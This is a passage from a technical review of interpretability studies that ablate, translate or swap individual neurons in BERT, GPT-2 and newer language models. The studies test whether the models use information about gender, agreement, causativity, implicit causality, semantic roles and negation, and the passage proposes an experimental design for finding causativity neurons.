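The same gap between encoding and use exists for a property of meaning. *John praised Mary because he?* (2021) tested several models on implicit causality, the tendency of a verb to suggest which person caused an event. All of them encoded it reliably, but some used it more than others in their predictions.

### Changing neurons and reading the output

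Antverg and Belinkov tested whether multilingual BERT uses individual neurons. They took a word's vector at layer 2, 7 or 12, changed its top-ranked neurons and ran the remaining layers. The word was visible to the model, so the correct output was the word itself. They tested tense, number and gender in English, Spanish and French, using the three rankings described earlier.

They compared two ways of changing the neurons. Ablation sets them to zero. Translation moves them from the average of one class towards the average of the other:

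new hᵢ = hᵢ + αᵢ (qᵢ(z′) − qᵢ(z))

Here hᵢ is the activation of neuron i, qᵢ(z) is its average for words with the current value (such as masculine), and qᵢ(z′) is its average for words with the other value (such as feminine). The coefficient αᵢ falls from a chosen number β for the highest-ranked neuron to zero for the lowest-ranked. Antverg and Belinkov tried values of β from 1 to 12 and chose 8.

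The researchers then counted how often the output was wrong and, separately, how often it had the same lemma (dictionary form) as the original word but a different value for the attribute. For example, if they changed the neurons for tense, "made" instead of "makes" would count toward the second number. "Make" wouldn't, because the tense is the same, and neither would "prepared", because it is a different verb.

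For Spanish gender at layer 2, changing the top 50 Probeless neurons gave these results:

| Change | Right lemma, changed gender | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 37% | 49% |
| Ablation | 0% | 1% |

About three quarters of the errors caused by translation were therefore of the intended kind, which is good evidence that the model uses the gender information in these neurons. The same neurons seem irrelevant from the ablation result alone.

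A ranking that does well with probes may not find the neurons that the model uses. The Gaussian method gave the best small sets for probing but generally had the weakest effects in these tests. For English tense at layer 2, translation changed the tense while keeping the lemma in 26% of cases with 150 Gaussian neurons, 39% with 60 LCA neurons and 38% with 30 Probeless neurons. Probeless usually did best in multilingual BERT, though LCA was about as good in XLM-R, a second multilingual model.

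However, the comparison favours Probeless. Translation moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference. Its top neurons therefore tend to move furthest, and its bottom neurons hardly move. Antverg and Belinkov found that translating the neurons ranked worst had no effect on the output, but this would be likely for Probeless's ranking even if the model relied on those neurons. A fairer comparison would keep the total size of the change the same for every ranking.

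The changes can also be unnaturally large. Suppose that a neuron averages 0.5 in masculine words and 0.3 in feminine ones, and that its current value is 0.6. With a coefficient of 8, translation moves it to

0.6 + 8 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −1.0

This is far beyond the feminine average, and the neuron may never take such a value in a real sentence. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) argues that a changed answer alone does not show that an added vector has recreated an activation the model would compute naturally. So the 37% is better evidence that the neurons can control gender in the output than that they do so in ordinary use.

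### Why ablation results are hard to interpret

In most of their tests, Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without increasing the error rate. At layers 7 and 12, the number was 200 to 300. The model may still use those neurons.

One reason is that the remaining neurons may carry the same information. Later layers can also restore what researchers remove. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) discusses an experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who removed everything a linear classifier could use to detect properties such as parts of speech. When they did this in BERT's early layers, linear classifiers could often detect the properties again in later layers, probably because BERT also stores the information in a form that such classifiers miss.

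The effect of setting a neuron to zero also depends on its usual activations. If a neuron averages 0.1 in causative sentences and 3 in noncausative ones, setting it to zero makes every sentence look causative on that neuron. If its averages are 0.1 and −0.1, zero is halfway between them. If its activation is usually close to zero, ablation barely changes it.

A high error rate isn't evidence that the ablated neurons handle gender or tense either, because general damage to the model also causes errors. Antverg and Belinkov's results show signs of such damage. When their ablations did cause errors, the model mostly produced common words such as "and" and "if". After they zeroed 600 to 700 neurons, it mostly produced meaningless punctuation. In some tests, ablating from the bottom of the ranking gave better results than ablating from the top.

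Ablating random neurons gives a baseline for the damage caused by ablating targeted ones. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compares zeroing the neurons it had linked to syntax with zeroing random neurons, drawn with five seeds. Zeroing the targeted neurons lowered accuracy by at most about 3%, and this largest drop occurred in models without the study's priming. In those models, later layers seemed to compensate for changes to early ones.

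An intervention that improves performance is even better evidence that the model uses the neurons, because random damage seldom improves performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes an early example, in which researchers trained a probe to detect whether a subject was singular or plural and used it to adjust the model's activations. The model then chose the right verb form more often.

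### Neurons behind subject-verb agreement

Causal mediation analysis avoids arbitrary values like zero by giving a neuron the activation it would have had in a slightly different sentence. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) used it to study how models choose between forms like "observes" and "observe".

They start with the ratio

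y = P(wrong verb form) / P(right verb form)

Suppose that after "The doctor near the cars", a model gives "observe" a probability of 0.01 and "observes" 0.04, so y is 0.25. With "The doctors near the cars", "observe" gets 0.05 and "observes" 0.01. The ratio of "observe" to "observes" is now 5. The total effect of changing the subject is the relative change in this ratio:

total effect = 5 / 0.25 − 1 = 19

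To measure a single neuron's contribution, researchers run the model on the singular sentence but set that neuron to its value from the plural sentence. If the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the neuron's natural indirect effect is 0.30/0.25 − 1, or 0.2. All the other neurons start from their values for the singular sentence, so the change in the output comes from this neuron.

Finlayson and colleagues used six types of sentences, with up to 300 of each. When the verb came directly after its subject, the total effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model's size. An effect of 1,000 means the right verb form is roughly 32 times as likely as the wrong one, whether the subject is singular or plural. The effect was close to zero in models with random weights, so it must come from training.

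In GPT-2, the neurons' indirect effects increased towards the top layers when the verb came directly after the subject. When other words separated the two, even a single adverb, the effects were largest in the first layer and the upper-middle layers. GPT-2 therefore seems to have two mechanisms, which probing accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed. XLNet, one of the models in the causativity study, had only the second pattern.

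*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) extended the method to BERT's 9,984 neurons and to models of other languages. It also tested whether the neurons were specific to agreement. One control measured neurons' effects on common word pairs, such as "police officer", and another on typical descriptions, such as "red apple". In multilingual BERT, the 30 most influential neurons for agreement had almost no overlap with the top 30 for either control, but the different types of agreement sentence shared neurons with each other. Two random sets of 30 would share at least one neuron only about 9% of the time.

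They then changed neurons in groups of 96, starting with the most influential. In English BERT, changing the first group matched the total effect of changing the sentence. The effect peaked at about 580 neurons (5.8%) and then declined. In multilingual BERT, the total effect for simple sentences was close to zero, although the best set of neurons had an effect of about 340. Mueller and colleagues suggest that many neurons have weak effects in the wrong direction, which together cancel out the strong effects. A model can therefore have neurons that respond strongly to a property even when its output barely changes.

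But the measure makes negative effects look weaker than they are. It gives an effect of 99 for a neuron that multiplies the ratio by 100, and only −0.99 for one that divides it by 100. Taking logarithms makes the two effects equal in size. *CausalGym* (2024), a set of linguistic tests for methods of this kind, uses a log odds-ratio, which is zero when an intervention has no effect.

### Finding an output that depends on causativity

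Seyffarth and colleagues report no intervention. A literature search found no published intervention on causativity in a language model, although one may exist.

The closest work concerns other properties of verbs. Zhou (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied verb bias, which is how strongly a verb tends to occur with particular sentence structures. Editing the direction that represents this bias in large language models' vectors changed which structures the models favoured afterwards. The vectors also contained signals that might have explained how the models adapt to earlier sentences, but the models did not use them in later output. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) changed the contexts in which verbs such as "cost" and "resemble" appeared in a model's training text, and found that affectedness, or how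 much an event changes the verb's object, influences whether the model accepts a verb in the passive. Affectedness is close to causativity, but the study changed the training data, not neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov's score can't be used for causativity, because English verbs usually have the same form whether or not they are causative. If an intervention made "broke" noncausative, the right output would still be "broke". A few verbs come in pairs, such as "kill" and "die", but "John ___ Bill" allows only "killed" and "Bill ___" only "died", so grammar alone would determine which one fits.

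Researchers could instead look at what the model predicts later in the text, such as the result of the event. After "Kim broke the window", BERT could fill the gap in "The window is now ___", and researchers could compare the probabilities of "broken" and "fine". This distinguishes "broke" from "touched". But the window is also broken after "The window broke", so the comparison tests for the change (the part after CAUSE in Dowty's notation) and not for what caused it.

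Another option is an agent phrase, such as "This was done by ___". The name "Kim" should be more likely to fill the blank after "Kim broke the window" than after "The window broke". But it should be just as likely after "Kim ate an apple", so this outcome detects agents rather than causation.

A paraphrase with "made" comes closer to the meaning of CAUSE. Consider these two texts:

- "Kim was there and broke the window. In other words, Kim ___ the window break."
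- "Kim was there and the window broke. In other words, Kim ___ the window break."

The two texts contain the same words. "Made" and "saw" both fit the gap grammatically, but "made" suits the first text and "saw" the second. If the model uses causativity, replacing the neurons' values in the second text with those from the first should raise the probability of "made".

The paraphrase has a weakness, which is that "broke" has an object and an agent only in the first text. A neuron that detected either could pass the test. Combining it with the result outcome helps, because "Kim broke the window" and "Kim touched the window" both have an object and an agent. The table shows whether swapping neurons between the two sentences should affect the output, depending on what the neurons detect:

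| Neurons detect | "Kim broke the window" / "The window broke" (made or saw) | "Kim broke the window" / "Kim touched the window" (broken or fine) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct objects | Yes | No |
| Agents | Yes | No |
| Changes of state | No | Yes |
| Causation | Yes | Yes |

A large set could pass both tests by including some neurons for objects and others for changes of state. Researchers should therefore run both tests on single neurons and very small sets too. They should also report disputed verbs like "eat" separately.

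### Where to intervene

Seyffarth and colleagues selected neurons in the [CLS] vector of models fine-tuned for sentiment. BERT predicts a missing word from the vector at the gap, so changing the final [CLS] vector has no effect on that prediction. Changes to [CLS] in earlier layers could reach the gap through attention, but BERT probably doesn't pass much information about the verb that way, because the gap can attend to the verb directly. The fine-tuned models also output a sentiment label instead of a word, so changing their neurons might show that the neurons matter for sentiment, but not whether the models use them for properties such as causativity.

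A better test would intervene on the verb's own vector in the original BERT. Researchers would have to rank the neurons again for that vector, because a coordinate that is informative in [CLS] may not be informative in the verb's vector. They would also have to intervene before the last layer, because information from the verb can reach the gap only through attention in later blocks.

A null result at the verb would be inconclusive, because the model could determine who did what from the vectors for "Kim" and "window". *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) swaps vectors between two contexts at different points in the model to trace how information travels from a context word to the gap. Applying this method to causativity would show which words and layers matter before anyone looks for individual neurons.

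Testing [CLS] neurons directly would require a task in which the model answers from [CLS] and causativity affects the answer. One possibility is natural language inference, in which the model determines whether one sentence follows from another, as "The window broke" follows from "Kim broke the window". Ravfogel and colleagues propose a related experiment, which would alter the vectors in such a model so that they encode the participant affected by an event as its agent, and vice versa.

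### Running the test

The unmodified model has to pass first. If BERT doesn't give "made" a relatively higher probability after "Kim was there and broke the window" than after "Kim was there and the window broke", the paraphrase is a poor outcome for BERT, and researchers should try another one or a more capable model. (Mueller and colleagues' result for multilingual BERT is a reason not to give up on the neurons at this point.)

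The effect of changing a set of neurons could then be

effect = log(P′(made)/P′(saw)) − log(P(made)/P(saw))

where P is the probability before the change and P′ the probability after it. Suppose that "made" is five times as likely as "saw" in the first text and a fifth as likely in the second. The total difference is log 25, or about 3.2. If swapping 50 neurons into the second text makes the two words equally likely, the effect is log 5, or about 1.6. The 50 neurons would then account for half of the difference.

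The verbs for the sentences could come from Merlo and colleagues' templates, which include verbs of motion, as in "The man rolled the dice" and "The dice rolled". Testing each of BERT's 9,216 neurons above the embedding layer on 200 pairs would take about 1.8 million runs in each direction. This is manageable for BERT but would take a lot of compute for a large model. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses gradients to approximate the effects without a separate run for each component.

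Researchers should try swapping natural values before translation, since swapping avoids extreme activations. But swapping values from "broke" into "touched" could make the model treat the verb as "broke", which would make "broken" more likely because of the verb's identity. Translation is less prone to this problem because it uses averages over many verbs. Researchers could calculate the averages from verbs of emotion, apply the change to "touched", and compare "different" with "fine", which don't name a particular result.

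Part of Antverg and Belinkov's score is still useful for checking the verb's identity. After the intervention, the output at the verb's own position should still have the lemma "touch". If the lemma changes to "break" or "frighten", the intervention has changed the verb and not just its causativity.

The intervention also shouldn't change what BERT knows about transitivity. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tests this kind of knowledge with pairs of sentences that differ only in the verb. Only one of the two verbs fits the clause, which has an object in some pairs and none in others. BERT should prefer the right verb as often with the intervention as without it. When comparing verbs, it would help to match them on how readily they take an object. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) gives "bake" a transitivity factor of 0.314 and "chew" one of 0.316, so "bake", which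 alternates, could be compared with "chew", which doesn't.

The ratio of "made" to "saw" can change when both words have become very unlikely, so researchers should check fluency separately. They should report the combined probability of the two words and test whether BERT can still fill gaps elsewhere in the text, such as the "the" before "window". *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) treats measuring an intervention's reliability as a prerequisite for making claims about the model.

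Finally, the same tests should include many random sets of neurons from the same layers, and the reversed ranking. With translation, the random sets should move the verb's vector by the same total distance as the selected set. Swapping the verb's entire vector would show the largest effect available at that position. If the swap changed "saw" to "made" but no small set of neurons had nearly the same effect, the model would be using information in the verb's vector without relying on a few causativity neurons.

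## Neuron studies of negation, implicit causality and semantic roles

Researchers have changed neurons to test how language models handle three other properties of meaning. Implicit causality is a verb's tendency to make readers see its subject or its object as the cause of what happened. Semantic roles are the parts that participants play in an event, such as acting or being affected. Negation reverses what a sentence claims. All three are similar enough to causativity that the same methods apply, with many of the same difficulties.

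### Implicit causality

People expect to hear about Gary after "Gary scared Anna because", but about Anna after "Gary feared Anna because". In *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave people 32 pairs of openings like these. The participants attributed the cause to the subject 93% of the time after verbs like "scare" and 14% of the time after verbs like "fear".

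The team then looked for neurons behind the same tendency in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. They compared the probability of the expected pronoun ("he" after "Gary scared Anna because") with that of the other pronoun. Half of the sentences served to choose neurons and the other half to test them. A neuron's score was its direct effect, summed over the sentences used for choosing:

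score = Σ activation × (change in log(P(expected)/P(other)) per unit of activation)

If a neuron has an activation of 2 in one sentence, and each extra unit of activation raises the log ratio by 0.1, the neuron adds 0.2 to the score. This 0.2 estimates how much the log ratio would fall if the neuron were set to zero. Summing over sentences is useful because a neuron that always favours "he" raises the score when "he" is expected and lowers it when "she" is, so its contributions roughly cancel if the sentences are balanced.

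On the test sentences, the unmodified model had an average log ratio of 0.60, so the expected pronoun was typically about 1.8 times as likely as the other one. The table shows the average after each change:

| Change | Top 5 | Random 5 | Top 50 | Random 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Doubled | 1.14 | 0.61 | 3.47 | 0.60 |

Zeroing 50 neurons almost removed the preference, and doubling them made the expected pronoun about 32 times as likely as the other. Duan and colleagues don't say whether their neurons are coordinates of a layer's output or hidden units in the feed-forward blocks. GPT-2-XL has 76,800 such coordinates and four times as many hidden units, so 50 neurons are less than 0.1% of either.

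This is good evidence that the model uses these neurons, since zeroing them affected sentences that played no part in choosing them, and zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. It is less clear what the neurons represent. Zeroing the top 50 also reduced the standard deviation of the log ratio from 0.39 to 0.14, so the two pronouns became nearly equally likely in most sentences. That could happen if the neurons link pronouns to names in general, after other parts of the model have determined whom to blame. This could be tested with a sentence like "Anna was alone at home, and ___ was bored", where the pronoun has nothing to do with blame. If zeroing the neurons also made "he" about as likely as "she" there, their role would be to link pronouns to names in general.

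In a second task run by Duan and colleagues, GPT-2-XL tended to treat invented names ending in a vowel, like "Pelcra", as female, although the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Zeroing the top 50 neurons for this task reduced the effect from 0.51 to 0.03. The model presumably had to choose between "he" and "she" in this task too, so a large overlap between the two tasks' sets of neurons would have suggested that the shared neurons affect pronoun choice in general, but the study doesn't report the overlap.

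The sentences also come close to testing causativity, because "scare" is causative and "fear" isn't. Both sentences have an agent-like subject and an object, so a neuron that only detects objects can't tell them apart. But blame and causation diverge for other verbs. "Gary calmed Anna because" leads most readers to expect something about Anna, although "calm" is causative. If the top 50 neurons respond to causation, and push the model to blame the subject of causative verbs, doubling them should make "he" more likely as the next word, whereas if they respond to blame, doubling them should make "she" more likely.

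Duan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-2-XL was already an old model in 2024. A literature search found no later neuron study of implicit causality. In 2025, Duan studied syntax with a different group of colleagues. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) describes that work as tracking how units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences emerge during training.

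### Semantic roles

In "He opened the pack", the subject is the agent, while in "The console opens" it is the thing that changes. A model that represents semantic roles therefore has much of the information it needs to classify alternating verbs. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, looked for role neurons in four small models that they trained on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The models have between 0.4 million and 57 million parameters, excluding embeddings.

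Griffiths and Musolesi tested whether the models encoded semantic roles by having them find answers to questions in sentences. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the answer to "Who took a walk?" is the agent and the answer to "Where did someone take a walk?" is the location. They kept the transformer blocks fixed and trained a linear layer to mark the answer. F1 rose from 36.4% in the smallest model to 44.7% in the largest, compared with 24% to 26% when the blocks had random weights.

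However, this procedure also retrained the token embeddings. When Griffiths and Musolesi also froze the embeddings, except for that of the token separating the question from the sentence, the advantage over random blocks disappeared in the two smaller models and was 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger ones. The larger models' blocks seem to encode something about roles, but most of the original gap depended on retraining the embeddings.

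The neurons in this study are hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. Griffiths and Musolesi chose them by finding the directions along which activations vary most, keeping the directions that separated the roles, and taking the five neurons that contributed most to each of those directions, up to 20 neurons per layer.

The ratios that make some of these neurons look extremely specialised can be hard to interpret. One agent neuron in the second-smallest model had an average activation for agents 40.7 times its average across all roles. With only a dozen or so roles, a ratio that high is possible only if negative averages for some roles nearly cancel the positive ones, which makes the denominator tiny.

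The neurons may also respond to the question instead of the role. The input begins with the question, and questions about agents tend to start with "who" and questions about times with "when". A neuron that detects the word "when" would look like a time neuron. In the second-smallest model, the neurons selected for agents, locations and manner were mostly in the first two layers, which fits this explanation, but time neurons appeared in every layer.

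### The agent neurons whose removal helped

Griffiths and Musolesi tested the neurons' importance by setting their weights to zero, fine-tuning the model on the questions and measuring its score for the corresponding role. Removing time neurons lowered the score for times in all four models. Removing agent neurons lowered the score for agents in the two smaller models but raised it in the two larger ones, by 14.4 percentage points in the largest. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that agent neurons are useful in small models but interfere in larger ones.

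The published scores are percentages, but they all match whole numbers of correct answers in a set of 500 questions, of which 104 are about agents and 41 about times. Converting them gives these counts before and after the removal:

| Model (parameters) | Agent answers correct, of 104 | Time answers correct, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny (0.4M) | 3 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| Small (3.2M) | 14 → 12 | 6 → 4 |
| Base (18.9M) | 13 → 15 | 10 → 9 |
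| Medium (56.7M) | 10 → 25 | 5 → 3 |

The consistent effect for time neurons is therefore a loss of one or two answers per model. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The only large change is the gain of 15 agent answers in the largest model.

Even that gain may have little to do with agents. Before the removal, the largest model scored only 5.4% on the 500 questions. Fine-tuned versions of the same model averaged 65.8% on the full validation set, and models with random blocks reached about 26%. The 500 questions may be harder, but the gap is so large that the model probably hadn't learned the task properly in this experiment. Removing the agent neurons raised its overall score to 11.2%, but removing the neurons for manner (how somebody did something) raised it nearly as much, to 10.0%. If the run without removal went badly,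 almost any other run would look like an improvement.

Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the test on larger models that others had trained, with five runs each and random neurons for comparison. This time they didn't retrain the models after zeroing the neurons. The table shows the change in the agent score in percentage points:

| Model (parameters) | Agent neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
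| GPT-2 (124M) | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-2 (355M) | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Pythia (70M) | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| Pythia (160M) | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Pythia (410M) | +0.5 | +0.1 |

These results are much more convincing. The effect fades to about zero as the models grow, and the +0.5 isn't a reversal, since its standard deviation is 1.5. The effect of time neurons isn't consistent here either, at −0.5 in the smaller GPT-2 and −3.9 in the larger one.

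Larger models may spread the information about agents over more neurons, so removing a few makes less difference. Part of the pattern could also come from the limit of 20 neurons per layer. In the team's own models, that limit is 3.9% of the hidden units in a layer of the smallest model and 0.65% in the largest. But the limit can't explain much of the drop between the two GPT-2 models, because their layers are closer in width.

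A genuine reversal would still be possible, and it would show why the claim that a neuron "carries" a role is ambiguous. Griffiths and Musolesi chose neurons by when they are active, whereas ablation measures how their output affects later layers. A neuron could encode the agent role, in that it is active mainly for agents, and still push the model towards wrong answers. Removing a neuron can also have no effect because other neurons perform the same function. The effect of removal can therefore be positive, negative or zero whichever role the neuron's activations follow, so researchers have to report that role and the effect of removal separately.

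The fading effect also means that a result from one model size may not hold at another. Standard BERT, with about 110 million parameters, is closest in size to the smaller GPT-2, where agent neurons mattered most, but it is a different kind of model, so the comparison is only a rough guide. If BERT also has influential agent neurons, a search for causativity neurons among alternating verbs would probably find those agent neurons.

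### Negation

In the undated student paper *Probing for Neurons that Encode and Exploit Negation in BERT*, Ross, Sullivan and Seltzer looked for a single neuron that BERT uses for negation. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then negated the first sentence in 6,341 pairs. The negation reversed 58% of the judgments that the second sentence followed in one version of the model and 66% in the other. But copying any one neuron's value from the negated pair into the original pair had almost no effect in the three late layers they tested.

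So BERT used negation without relying on any single late neuron, though a group of neurons might have had a clear effect. Ross and colleagues recorded changes in probability, which could also hide small contributions. If the model gives its answer a probability of 99%, a neuron that lowers the log odds by 0.5 lowers that probability only to about 98.4%.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, provide stronger evidence from newer models. They asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" On average, the models repeated the answer to the ordinary question in 37% to 71% of the cases where that answer had been correct. The team then studied how Google's Gemma 3 12B produces a different answer, such as "Paris", when it succeeds. They scored each hidden unit in the relevant feed-forward blocks by

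score = (change in activation caused by "not") × (change in log(P(new answer)/P(old answer)) per unit of activation)

The formula resembles the one for implicit causality, but it uses the change in activation between two matched sentences instead of the whole activation. A neuron that is equally active with and without "not" scores zero on every pair. The formula would suit causativity well, with pairs such as "Kim broke the window" and "Kim touched the window".

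The top 1% of neurons (3,533) accounted for 39.7% of the total positive score, so the effect is fairly concentrated, although most of the score lies outside this set. Setting these neurons to their values from the question without "not" shifted the model's preference on new questions more than doing the same to random neurons. The model therefore uses these neurons.

But the neurons don't seem to represent negation. They promote particular answers of the right type, such as "Paris" for capitals, and tend to promote the same ones regardless of which answer the question excludes. If the model were asked what is not the capital of France, such neurons would push it towards "Paris", the one wrong answer. Yoon and colleagues found the signal for "not" in a direction that combines many coordinates of a layer's output. Removing that direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

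A search for causativity neurons could go wrong in the same way. If researchers rank neurons by their effect on "made" and "saw" in "Kim ___ the window break", the top neurons may simply promote the word "made". They would also pass the test on new verbs, because "made" is the right answer there too. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the same neurons affect other outputs that depend on causation but don't involve "made".

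Negation also provides a clearer case of removal improving a model. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six models on 648 pairs of prompts, including "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Llama 3.1 8B preferred the right answer for 95.2% of the prompts without negation but only 50.5% of those with it. Adding the negation still shifted its preference in the right direction in 97.4% of pairs, so the model responded to "not", but often too weakly to change its answer.

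They then stopped the later attention layers from bringing in information from earlier words, which raised accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8%. All six models improved. Zhou and colleagues chose the starting layer using the same prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated, but the pattern is far more reliable than a single run on 500 questions. They conclude that the later layers promote topic-related words, such as "frog" after "amphibian", and that this competes with negation. When removing part of a model helps, researchers should check for a competing shortcut before concluding that the part represents the property badly.

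The two teams disagree about how the models process "not". Zhou and colleagues found that middle layers often build a representation of the opposite, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". They found words related to the negated phrase's opposite in over 80% of examples, and suppression of the phrase itself in over 30%. Yoon and colleagues instead describe a model that suppresses its original answer and gives a default one. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because "not a gas" suggests a few definite alternatives, while "not the capital of Spain" could describe almost any city.

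### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

None of these studies shows that its neurons serve the property in general. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested for this kind of generality in syntactic agreement, where one word's form has to match another's. Subjects agree with verbs ("the dogs bark"), determiners with nouns ("these dogs"), and pronouns like "herself" with the person they refer to. If a model has units for agreement in general, all three kinds should share them.

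The study covered seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. Its units are coordinates of each layer's output, like the neurons in the causativity study. For each phenomenon, the team selected the 1% of units whose activations differed most in size between the two kinds of sentence. When the team selected units separately on each half of the pairs, the two sets shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. With randomly assigned labels, the overlap was about 1%.

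The sets for different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other phenomena. This supports the idea of common agreement units, but some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word. In a control, the team replaced a noun or verb in a grammatical sentence with another that fitted the grammar, and the units that responded had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units, roughly halfway between the other two ranges.

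The team also tested whether the models use the units. Setting a phenomenon's top 1% to zero lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. Replacing activations with an average value instead of zero lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random units. Setting 5% of the units to zero lowered it by 15.2 and 12.7 points, respectively. Much of the damage in these two versions was therefore general. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* similarly found that ablating hidden states in its unprimed model harmed performance generally instead of isolating grammatical knowledge.

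Argument structure, the category closest to causativity, concerns the participants a verb allows. Its phenomena shared only slightly more units with each other than with phenomena from other categories, so they formed a much weaker group than the agreement phenomena did. Even a strong group would not have shown that the units distinguish causative from noncausative sentences, because the study compared acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones, and causative and noncausative sentences can both be grammatical.

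A version for causativity could select neurons separately for verbs of emotion, breaking and motion, using pairs of causative and noncausative sentences. The three sets should share more neurons with each other than with sets selected for direct objects or agents, or with neurons that respond when one noun replaces another. The last comparison makes the agreement result less clear.

Multilingual models would allow a harder test. In Gemma, agreement units for English overlapped by about 10% with those for Russian and 2% with those for Chinese, and across 57 languages the overlap was larger for languages with similar syntax. In Japanese, the verb's ending can mark whether a sentence is causative. If neurons selected on Japanese pairs also distinguished English causative sentences, memorised English verbs couldn't explain the result. The Japanese causative and noncausative sentences would still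 differ in whether they have an object, so the test would need noncausative sentences with objects in both languages.

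## Whether a single neuron is the right unit

A probe can read causativity from a layer even if no neuron in that layer separates causative from noncausative sentences by itself. Two neurons are enough to show this. Suppose that their activations for six sentences are as follows:

| Sentence | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, causative | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium, causative | 5 | 4 | 1 |
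| Long, causative | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Short, noncausative | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Medium, noncausative | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Long, noncausative | 7 | 8 | −1 |

No cut-off on A alone or B alone classifies more than four of the six sentences correctly. With fifty sentence lengths instead of three, the best cut-off would classify only 51% correctly. But A − B is 1 for every causative sentence and −1 for every noncausative one, so a linear probe with weights of 1 and −1 classifies them all correctly.

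Neurons A and B both respond mostly to length and only slightly to causativity. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Causativity lies along the direction (1, −1), a particular combination of the two activations. Some of the 1,000 BERT neurons that LCA selected could be like A and B, which are of little use alone for detecting causativity. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* describes a many-to-many relationship, in which one concept can involve many neurons and one neuron can be involved in many concepts.

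### Coordinates and hidden units

How likely this is depends partly on what counts as a neuron. Seyffarth and colleagues used the coordinates of each layer's output vector. The next block reads that vector through weight matrices, which can combine the coordinates in any way. An engineer could therefore replace A and B with (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2, adjust the weights to match, and get almost the same model. One coordinate of the new model would carry causativity by itself. (The match isn't exact, because BERT also has a normalisation step that rescales each coordinate separately. This gives the original coordinates some special status, but not much.)

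The hidden units of the feed-forward blocks are different. BERT has 3,072 of them in each block, and each one computes

h = g(w · x + b)

Here x is the vector that enters the block, w and b are the unit's input weights and constant, and g is a nonlinear function. The unit adds h × v to the block's output, where v is the vector of its output weights.

Because g applies to each unit separately, mixing two units changes what the block computes. The simplest common choice of g turns negative numbers into zero, so inputs of 3 and −3 give outputs of 3 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become 4.24 and 0, which g leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives 3 and −3 instead of 3 and 0.

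Arora, Wu and colleagues suggest in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that this is why hidden units do better than output coordinates in their experiments. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each unit by its estimated effect on the model's preference for the right verb form. They then kept the highest-scoring units and set the rest to their average activations, to see how many units were needed to preserve the preference. It took about 100 times as many coordinates of the feed-forward block's output as hidden units. With a better scoring method, about 200 hidden units preserved almost all of the preference, and ablating them removed almost all of it.

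These were simple template sentences, with 40 test pairs of each type, and agreement may be easier to localise than causativity. But the result is a good reason to repeat the 2021 search on hidden units. If causativity behaves like agreement, it could find a set much smaller than 1,000.

### What a neuron's strongest inputs show

One can also look for groups of neurons that respond to the same sentences. Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021), in *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, did this for the coordinates of BERT's twelve layers without choosing a property in advance. They ran 82 million sentences through the model and averaged each coordinate over the tokens of each sentence. For each of the 9,216 coordinates, they kept the 10,000 sentences with the highest averages and searched them for frequent words, word patterns and parts of speech.

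Some neurons are named after a single property, but their top sentences often suggest more than one. In the top sentences of the "noun neuron", 91.7% of the words are nouns, compared with 27.7% in the whole collection. But these sentences also average only 3.8 words, compared with 18.9, and their most frequent words include "William" and "John", so it could just as well be a neuron for short strings of names. About 80% of the top sentences for the "positive neuron" come from tweets with positive sentiment, yet one of its most frequent patterns is the word "Chapter" three times.

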